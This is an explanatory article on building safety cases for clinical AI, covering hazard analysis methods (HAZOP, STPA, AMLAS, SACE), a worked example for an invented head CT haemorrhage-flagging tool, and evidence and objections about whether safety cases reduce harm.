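One way to find hazards for the hazard log is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry. People who know the process go through it together, one step at a time. At each step they apply a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", and ask what would happen if the step went wrong in that way.

For the head CT tool, the group might include a radiologist, a radiographer, a hospital IT engineer and someone from the manufacturer. The table shows what they might write for the step where the tool sends a flag to the radiologist's queue.

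| Guide word | What could happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | The flag never arrives | The bleed stays in its ordinary place in the queue |
| Late | The flag arrives after an hour | The patient loses most of the benefit |
| More | The tool flags every scan | The queue goes back to order of arrival |
| Other than | The flag attaches to another patient's scan | A normal scan moves forward and the bleed waits |

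The group would then look for the causes of each problem and decide how to control them. An accuracy test on stored scans would usually reveal only the problem in the third row. The others involve the connection between the tool and the hospital, which such a test leaves out.

HAZOP works well for steps that happen in a known order. It works less well for gradual changes in how people behave, such as a radiologist trusting the flags a little more each month. Hagiwara and colleagues make this criticism in their comparison of methods, noting that HAZOP doesn't explicitly model feedback or trust.

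### Analysing the control loop with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers, which can be people or machines. Each controller acts on its estimate of what is happening and uses feedback to check that estimate. An accident can therefore happen even if every part works as designed, for example when a clinician misunderstands a correct output and acts on it.

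Hagiwara and colleagues used STPA for the analysis of clinicians and diagnostic systems described earlier. They worked in four steps:

1. They named the losses they wanted to prevent, such as harm to the patient or a delayed treatment decision, and five hazards that could lead to them.
2. They drew the control loop and listed five actions in it. The system gives a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the system explains its answer, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician makes the final decision.
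3. For each action they asked whether it could be dangerous if someone left it out, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. This produced 12 unsafe actions.
4. They looked for reasons why each unsafe action might occur and found 22 scenarios. In one, the system's explanation is technically correct but doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician draws the wrong conclusion.

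The analysis deliberately excluded bad data and faults in the algorithm, so a safety case would need other methods to cover those.

Finding a hazard is easier than showing that a control works. Hagiwara and colleagues propose discouraging blind trust by showing clinicians how closely different explanation methods agree about an image. They tested the idea on 40 images of skin lesions by measuring how much two kinds of heat map overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat an overlap of 0.4 or less as a warning sign, but the average was 0.13, so nearly every image would trigger a warning. In their worked example, a clinician looks again because the overlap is 0.363, although that is far above the average. They haven't tested the interface with clinicians, and they acknowledge that disagreement between explanations doesn't mean the diagnosis is wrong.

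The same method finds a different problem in the head CT example. The radiologist's main action is to open the next scan, which becomes unsafe if they keep putting off unflagged scans. This could happen because the feedback is poor, since a radiologist sees many unflagged scans without a bleed and only rarely one with a bleed the tool missed, perhaps two a month across the whole department. An inexpensive control would be to send every radiologist a monthly list of the missed bleeds and how long each patient waited.

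### The six stages of AMLAS

The NHS standards require a safety case for a product but don't explain how to argue that a neural network is good enough. AMLAS, the University of York method that SMIRK's developers used, provides a way to make that argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Engineers fill in a ready-made GSN pattern at the end of each stage, and the completed patterns form the safety case for the learned component.

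**Scoping.** Before choosing a type of model, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Other safeguards can reduce what the component has to achieve, so a cancer screening tool needs different requirements depending on how carefully an independent clinician checks its output.

**Requirements.** They turn each requirement into something measurable. For example, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. The requirements must always cover both performance and robustness, where robustness is the model's ability to cope with inputs somewhat different from its training data. They should also reflect that some errors are worse than others. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than one that reads it as 70.

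Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that only just meets them. For the head CT tool, a programmer could simulate a year of scans in which it flags exactly 90% of haemorrhages and see how long the patients wait. This would test whether 90% is a sensible target before anyone trains a model.

The **data** must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for acute kidney injury that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. For accuracy, they cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

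Checking completeness means looking for missing combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination. Developers must then say what is missing and why the gap is acceptable.

Developers also need three separate sets of data: one to build the model, one to test it during development and one for final verification. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the developers must not see this data. If they did, they could correct the model's errors on those particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

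**Learning.** Developers train several candidate models and record why they chose one. The best choice depends on the consequences of different errors. In a study of referrals for eye disease, a model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist did so 20 times. For safety, this comparison is more useful than overall accuracy, because patients whose urgent cases are missed could lose their sight.

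During **verification**, people sufficiently independent of the developers check that the model meets every safety requirement, using testing, mathematical proof or both. They must report the results in terms a safety engineer can use, such as performance in rain rather than tolerance of small changes in pixel values.

In the deployment stage, engineers connect the model to the real system and test it in realistic scenarios, which in medicine can follow the steps of a patient's care. They list the errors they expect and design the system to remain safe when those errors occur. They also monitor the assumptions behind the safety case, such as the kind of scanner in use. They must repeat this stage whenever they deploy an update.

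Developers can return to earlier stages when they find a problem. If verification shows that the head CT tool misses bleeds on one scanner, they may have to go back to the data stage and collect more scans, or change the requirements so that the tool doesn't cover that scanner.

AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, so it suits a haemorrhage detector. It doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes that the requirements given to the learned component are correct, which has to be shown in the safety work on the wider system.

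### What SACE and the BIG argument add

SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), another York method, covers the rest of the system. Engineers first describe where and how the system will operate, then look for dangerous scenarios and work out how it can stay safe in them. They also have to plan for failures and for situations outside the intended operating conditions. SACE produces the safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given.

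At the invented hospital, a team using SACE would consider the queue, the radiologists, the network and the alarm as well as the model. The team might find that hiring another night radiologist would reduce delays more than improving the model would, which it would not discover by using AMLAS alone.

York researchers published the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument in 2025. It combines SACE and AMLAS with an ethics argument about whether a system's benefits, risks and any loss of control are shared fairly among the people it affects. Patients with a haemorrhage gain from the head CT tool, but patients with dangerous brain swelling and no bleed may wait longer. The tool could reduce total harm and still be unfair to the second group, so the hospital would have to justify this trade-off or protect those patients in another way.

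The BIG argument also covers general-purpose models, such as the one inside the hospital's headache assistant. These models can have dangerous abilities or behaviours that nobody intended, so the safety case has to address the model's general behaviour as well as its performance on one task. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so each discovery may change what the safety case has to cover.

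When testers have no agreed set of right answers, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing by comparison. For example, the hospital might claim that the headache assistant sends home no more patients with a haemorrhage than its telephone nurses did. This is easier to test than a claim of absolute safety, but it is only as reassuring as the nurses' record, which the hospital may never have measured.

### A safety case for the head CT tool

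Consider one entry in the invented hospital's hazard log, "haemorrhage scan left low in the queue". The harm is brain damage or death because treatment starts too late. HAZOP and STPA would suggest several causes:

- The tool misses the bleed.
- The scan never reaches the tool, or the flag never reaches the queue.
- The flag attaches to the wrong patient.
- Radiologists put off unflagged scans.
- A new scanner or a software update makes the tool less accurate.

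The hospital first needs a limit for the whole system. For example, its clinicians might decide that at most one haemorrhage patient in 1,000 should wait more than four hours for someone to open their scan.

For such a delay to happen, the tool must fail to flag the scan, the scan must then be one that would wait more than four hours, no doctor can have phoned about it, and the alarm for unread scans must fail to get a response. If radiologists always open flagged scans in time, the share of haemorrhage patients affected is

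share not flagged × share that would wait over four hours × share without a phone call × share of alarms that fail

Using the earlier estimates, one unflagged scan in ten would wait that long and doctors phone about half of those. Without an alarm, the tool could leave only 2% of haemorrhages unflagged. Even the top of the confidence interval for its sensitivity, 97.3%, falls short of that. If the alarm works four times out of five, the tool can leave 10% unflagged:

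0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

The measurable requirement is therefore that the tool flags at least 90% of haemorrhages. It also needs a second requirement, because a tool that flagged every scan would meet the first and leave the queue in order of arrival. The hospital might allow flags on at most 15% of scans without a haemorrhage. In the test, the tool flagged 10% of these scans, with an upper limit of about 12%.

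The table sets out the claims that the argument depends on.

| Claim | Evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| The tool meets both accuracy requirements on the test scans | The hospital's test on 1,000 past scans | Black-box results |
| The test scans resemble future ones, their labels are right and the tool did not train on them | Scanner lists, labelling records, patient identifiers | Data records |
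| At least 99% of scans reach the tool, and each flag returns to the right patient | Acceptance tests and shadow deployment | Black-box results on live data |
| Radiologists open flagged scans promptly and do not put off the others | Instructions to staff, waiting times before and after | Workflow controls and monitoring |
| Staff respond to at least four alarms in five before the four-hour limit | Staff rota, alarm records | Workflow controls and monitoring |
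| All of this remains true | Monthly error counts, notice of updates, repeated tests | Monitoring |

The first claim has only a small margin. If the tool's true sensitivity is 91%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and the network loses 1% of scans, the tool would flag about 90.1% of haemorrhages. If the network loses 2%, that share would fall to about 89.2%, which is below the requirement.

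Testing the network is much easier than testing the tool's accuracy, because any head scan can be used, whether or not it shows a bleed. By the zero-failure rule, 299 scans without a lost or misplaced flag would support the 99% claim. The hospital takes about 27 head scans a day, so a shadow deployment could collect that many in about 11 days.

The hospital needs the manufacturer's help to support the second claim. It can list its own scanners and have its own radiologists recheck the labels, but only the manufacturer knows which patients were in the training data. If the manufacturer refuses to say, the hospital could use scans taken after training finished.

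### The weakest link

The claim about the alarm is probably the weakest. Suppose the alarm sounds when a scan has waited three hours. An alarm after one hour would sound for a large share of the queue, since unflagged scans wait more than two hours on average. The tool would leave about 8,575 scans a year unflagged. If one in ten of those would otherwise wait over four hours, the alarm would sound more than 850 times a year, and only two or three of those scans would show a haemorrhage, which is likely to cause alert fatigue.

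The safeguards may also fail together on busy nights, when scans wait longest and staff have less time to phone or respond to alarms. Suppose that on those nights doctors phone about only a quarter of the delayed scans and half the alarms go unanswered. With the tool working exactly as it did in the test, the share of haemorrhage patients affected would be

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0019, or about one in 530

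That is nearly twice the limit, although nothing is wrong with the software. More accuracy testing would not reveal the problem, but the hospital could find it by switching on the alarm before the tool arrives and recording how staff respond on the busiest nights. If staff respond too slowly, the hospital could send the alarm to a second radiologist outside the department.

### When to withdraw the tool

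The safety case should state in advance what would make the hospital stop using the tool, because people find it harder to agree on a limit once they depend on a product. But withdrawing the tool can also put patients at risk. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 80%, it would no longer meet its requirement, but with a working alarm, about one haemorrhage patient a year would wait over four hours. With the alarm and no tool, about five would.

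A rise in missed bleeds should therefore lead first to an investigation. The hospital sees about 125 haemorrhages every three months, and at a sensitivity of 95% the tool would miss about six of them. The clinical safety officer could investigate if it missed 13 or more. If the tool's sensitivity had not changed, it would miss that many by chance in about one three-month period in 100. If its sensitivity had fallen to 90%, it would do so about half the time, and at 80% it almost always would.

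The hospital should switch the tool off immediately if a flag attaches to the wrong patient, if the manufacturer changes the software without notice, or if three days pass without a flag when the tool normally produces about four a day. In each case, the evidence in the safety case no longer describes the system that is running. The hospital should also withdraw the tool if haemorrhage patients no longer wait less than they did before it arrived, since it would have no benefit to offset the delays it causes other patients. With the tool off, the queue would return to order of arrival and the alarm would stay on.

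## What have clinical safety cases achieved, and what are the objections?

The example safety case for the head CT tool starts from a limit on dangerous delays and ends with monthly error counts. Published attempts at safety cases for real clinical AI systems are rare, and most cover only part of this sequence.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

One of the most detailed attempts at a clinical safety case concerns AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment recommender from Imperial College London. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to it. They couldn't require the model to recommend the right dose, because doctors disagree about what it is, so they used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions that are usually dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians had made them in a public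 database of intensive care records.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Clinicians made this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

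The original model chose the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

The team then retrained the model. The original model had received a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when a patient died. The retrained model also received a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, a figure the team reached by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

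So the hazard analysis led to a change in the model, which a good accuracy score might never have prompted. But nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remained, because a penalty only discourages a decision. The team also counted them in the training data, so the model might do worse on new patients. Since each hazard is a written rule, engineers could add a monitor that holds back any recommendation that breaks one and refers it to a doctor. A complete ban on these recommendations would be too strict because, for example, some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

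Such exceptions also make the comparison with clinicians less fair. Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate, and some involved dying patients whom the team had tried to exclude. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well.

### Why past records cannot show what would have happened

If a doctor gave a patient fluid and the patient died, the record can't show whether vasopressors would have saved them. Researchers can look for patients whose treatment happened to match the model's recommendations, but they will find few. The model chooses among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. If its choice matched the doctor's half the time, independently at each step, all 18 decisions over three days would match for about one patient in 262,000. Those patients might also have been less ill than the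 rest.

Because of this problem, Festor and colleagues did not assess how the hazardous decisions affected patients. They estimated an overall score for each set of decisions, which was 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original model and 90 for the retrained one. That score depends on the rewards and penalties the researchers chose, so it can't be converted into lives saved. The four hazards leave out others, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. The study provides part of the evidence for a safety case, but a trial would still be needed to show whether patients do better.

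### Two manufacturers and an ambulance service

Laher and colleagues examined whether AMLAS would suit companies that make clinical AI. Neither of the two manufacturers they questioned traced requirements from hazards in the clinical system to the model. Both mostly treated good performance figures as evidence of safety. The maker of mammogram-reading software said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety, but acknowledged that safety also depended on how hospitals used the product.

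The other company predicts which patients will need unplanned care. It wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases associated with extreme events such as death. A model with an AUC of 0.80 can still miss many patients who die, and no test of realistic size can show that such misses never happen. Starting from the clinical system would have raised more useful questions, such as how soon someone else would notice a missed patient getting worse.

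The review concluded that AMLAS was suitable for healthcare if companies received extra guidance, including on monitoring after deployment. But it relied on three one-hour workshops with each company, and company employees and a researcher from York, where AMLAS was developed, helped write it. It tested only whether companies could follow the method, not whether their products became safer.

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) had a wider scope. It set out a plan for assessing software from the Danish company Corti that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests. In an earlier Danish trial, the software recognised them better than operators did, but its help did not significantly improve operators' recognition. A safety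 case based only on the software's accuracy would not have shown this problem.

The team planned to interview 15 to 20 people at the Welsh Ambulance Service, write a safety case and test the system in simulation. They also wanted evidence that it could handle calls in Welsh, which might be too few to train it well. The University of York reported that the team had determined safety requirements for the clinical system. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* describes uncertainty over the legal requirements for sharing data for safety work. Preston, Sujan and Habli list the project as completed, but no finished safety case for the system appears to have been published, so outsiders can't judge the argument.

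### Infusion pumps

The FDA's main experience with safety cases comes from infusion pumps. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In 2010, the FDA proposed that companies applying to sell a new pump submit an assurance case, another name for a safety case. Its final guidance in 2014 kept this recommendation.

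The FDA did not extend the recommendation to medical devices in general. Companies don't usually publish their assurance cases, and there appears to be no published comparison of patient harm before and after the change. Serious pump recalls continued after 2014, but they are weak evidence against assurance cases, because hospitals keep pumps for years and many older designs never needed an assurance case.

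### How often NHS organisations have the documents

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests about safety cases to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. The 178 that gave figures reported 14,747 uses of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation using it. The percentages below add up to slightly more than 100 because not every organisation answered every question.

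| Safety case reports held | Share of products in use |
|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and the organisation's | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| The organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The figures cover all kinds of digital health products, including some older than the standards, and a missing report doesn't prove that a product is dangerous. Oskrochi also has a commercial interest, because he sells clinical safety services. The organisations disagreed about what to count, with one hospital trust reporting three products and another 1,115, but even a large counting error would leave many products without the required documents.

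Full compliance is possible. Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 products, said all their products had both reports. Central London Community Healthcare had both for 32 of its 48 systems, according to its *FOI/25/360* (2025).

The study didn't assess the quality of the safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues know of some that were barely altered templates, some that nobody updated after the product changed, and some that were copied from other organisations and not adapted to local conditions.

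### AI scribes

AI scribes, ambient voice products that draft consultation notes, are spreading under the same standards. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. But according to *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025), many clinicians were unaware of their legal duties. SSLMCs, which represents family doctors in Surrey and Sussex, says it is unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer and wants practices to share one. *For the record* notes that suppliers on the NHS's scribe registry certify themselves.

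On 6 August 2026, England's independent Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation into AI scribes in NHS hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026).

No full safety case for a scribe appears to have been published. The nearest work concerns systems that talk to patients. In a University of York thesis, Aftab developed a method for assuring clinical conversational agents and tried it in several case studies. The findings suggest that the method helps people identify failures that depend on context and trace how they dealt with each risk. *Ethics in conversation* gives interim findings from an ethics case for Dora, an AI system that phones patients. The researchers unexpectedly found risks to clinicians, including to their autonomy. Both projects identified problems worth investigating, but neither measured whether patients suffered less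 harm.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have revealed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

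Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders reply that a safety case can include that search, which is already part of AMLAS. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and clearer and rename them "risk cases". They remained common in the armed forces, though that doesn't show that they worked. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

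Leveson's objection is strong when the same people build and judge a system. Several of AI Clinician's developers helped choose the four hazards used to assess it, and manufacturers employ their own clinical safety officers. A hospital could reduce the bias by asking someone outside the project to argue against using the product and giving that person the power to delay its use.

### Paperwork in place of engineering

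The Nimrod Review also found that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and the copied NHS templates suggest the same problem. A poor safety case may be worse than none if managers take it as a reason to stop looking for hazards.

The usual reply is that this is a fault of bad safety cases, which is true but doesn't help a hospital recognise a bad one. A simple check would be to ask what changed because somebody wrote the safety case. The AI Clinician team could point to a retrained model. At the invented hospital, the changes would include the alarm for unread scans and the rules for switching the tool off. If nothing changed, either the product was already very well designed or the safety case only described what was there.

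### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case can contain precise test results and still give no overall probability that its main claim is true. The example safety case for the head CT tool depends on six claims. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each one. How confident the assessor should be that all six are true depends on how the doubts are related, which nobody knows. The figure is about 74% if the doubts are independent (0.95^6), 95% if one mistake would make all six claims false together, and 70% if only one claim can be false at a time.

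Researchers have proposed many ways to combine such judgments. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen of these methods in 2017 and found that they could give implausible results. So a regulator shouldn't accept a safety case just because someone has calculated that it is 97% convincing.

This objection applies to other kinds of evidence too. A hospital that relies on a measured sensitivity of 95% makes assumptions about labels and future patients, usually without giving their probabilities. A safety case at least lists such assumptions, so a reviewer can look for the weakest one and ask for more evidence.

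### Too few people with the right skills

Oskrochi and colleagues report that clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. That is very little preparation for judging whether a neural network's test data represent future patients. Reviewers also need to understand how people use the product, because assurance arguments about an AI function don't fully cover its interaction with clinicians, as Hagiwara and colleagues point out.

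The officers also have little time. A follow-up to the compliance study, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (August 2026), found that hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. Trusts in the first study reported an average of 107 products. Assuming 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days for each product annually. The actual time is probably even shorter, since most officers have other duties. The Doncaster and Bassetlaw hospital trust, DBTH (2025), described the task as "a small part of multiple peoples’ roles".

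The researchers propose assessing products centrally while hospitals manage local risks. They also propose better training and enforcement by a regulator. Central assessment would spare 100 hospitals from questioning the same manufacturer about the same training data. Each hospital would still need some safety staff to check its own network, staffing and alarms. Those staff could spend more time on products like the haemorrhage tool if low-risk products needed less paperwork.

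### Do safety cases reduce harm?

No study appears to have shown that safety cases reduce harm, in medicine or in other industries. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on the subject gave opinions or instructions instead of data, and medical studies since then have mainly examined whether people can write safety cases and whether they do.

The offshore oil industry provides some indirect evidence. The UK began to require safety cases there after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Serious oil and gas leaks later became less common, but companies also changed their equipment and management, and a new regulator took over, so nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed.

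Oskrochi and colleagues list software failures that harmed patients. In one, an error in a tool for estimating heart disease risk went unnoticed for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. Such failures show why hospitals should look for hazards in software, but they don't show that a safety case would have found this error.

The NHS could test the idea by giving hospitals trained safety officers in a random order. Hospitals with more safety staff would probably report more incidents, so researchers would need outcomes that don't depend on reporting, such as how long haemorrhage patients wait for someone to read their scans. In a quicker experiment, researchers could plant known faults in a product's test records and give the records to two groups of reviewers, with a safety case for only one group. This would show whether the safety case helps reviewers find faults, but not how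 many patients that would protect.
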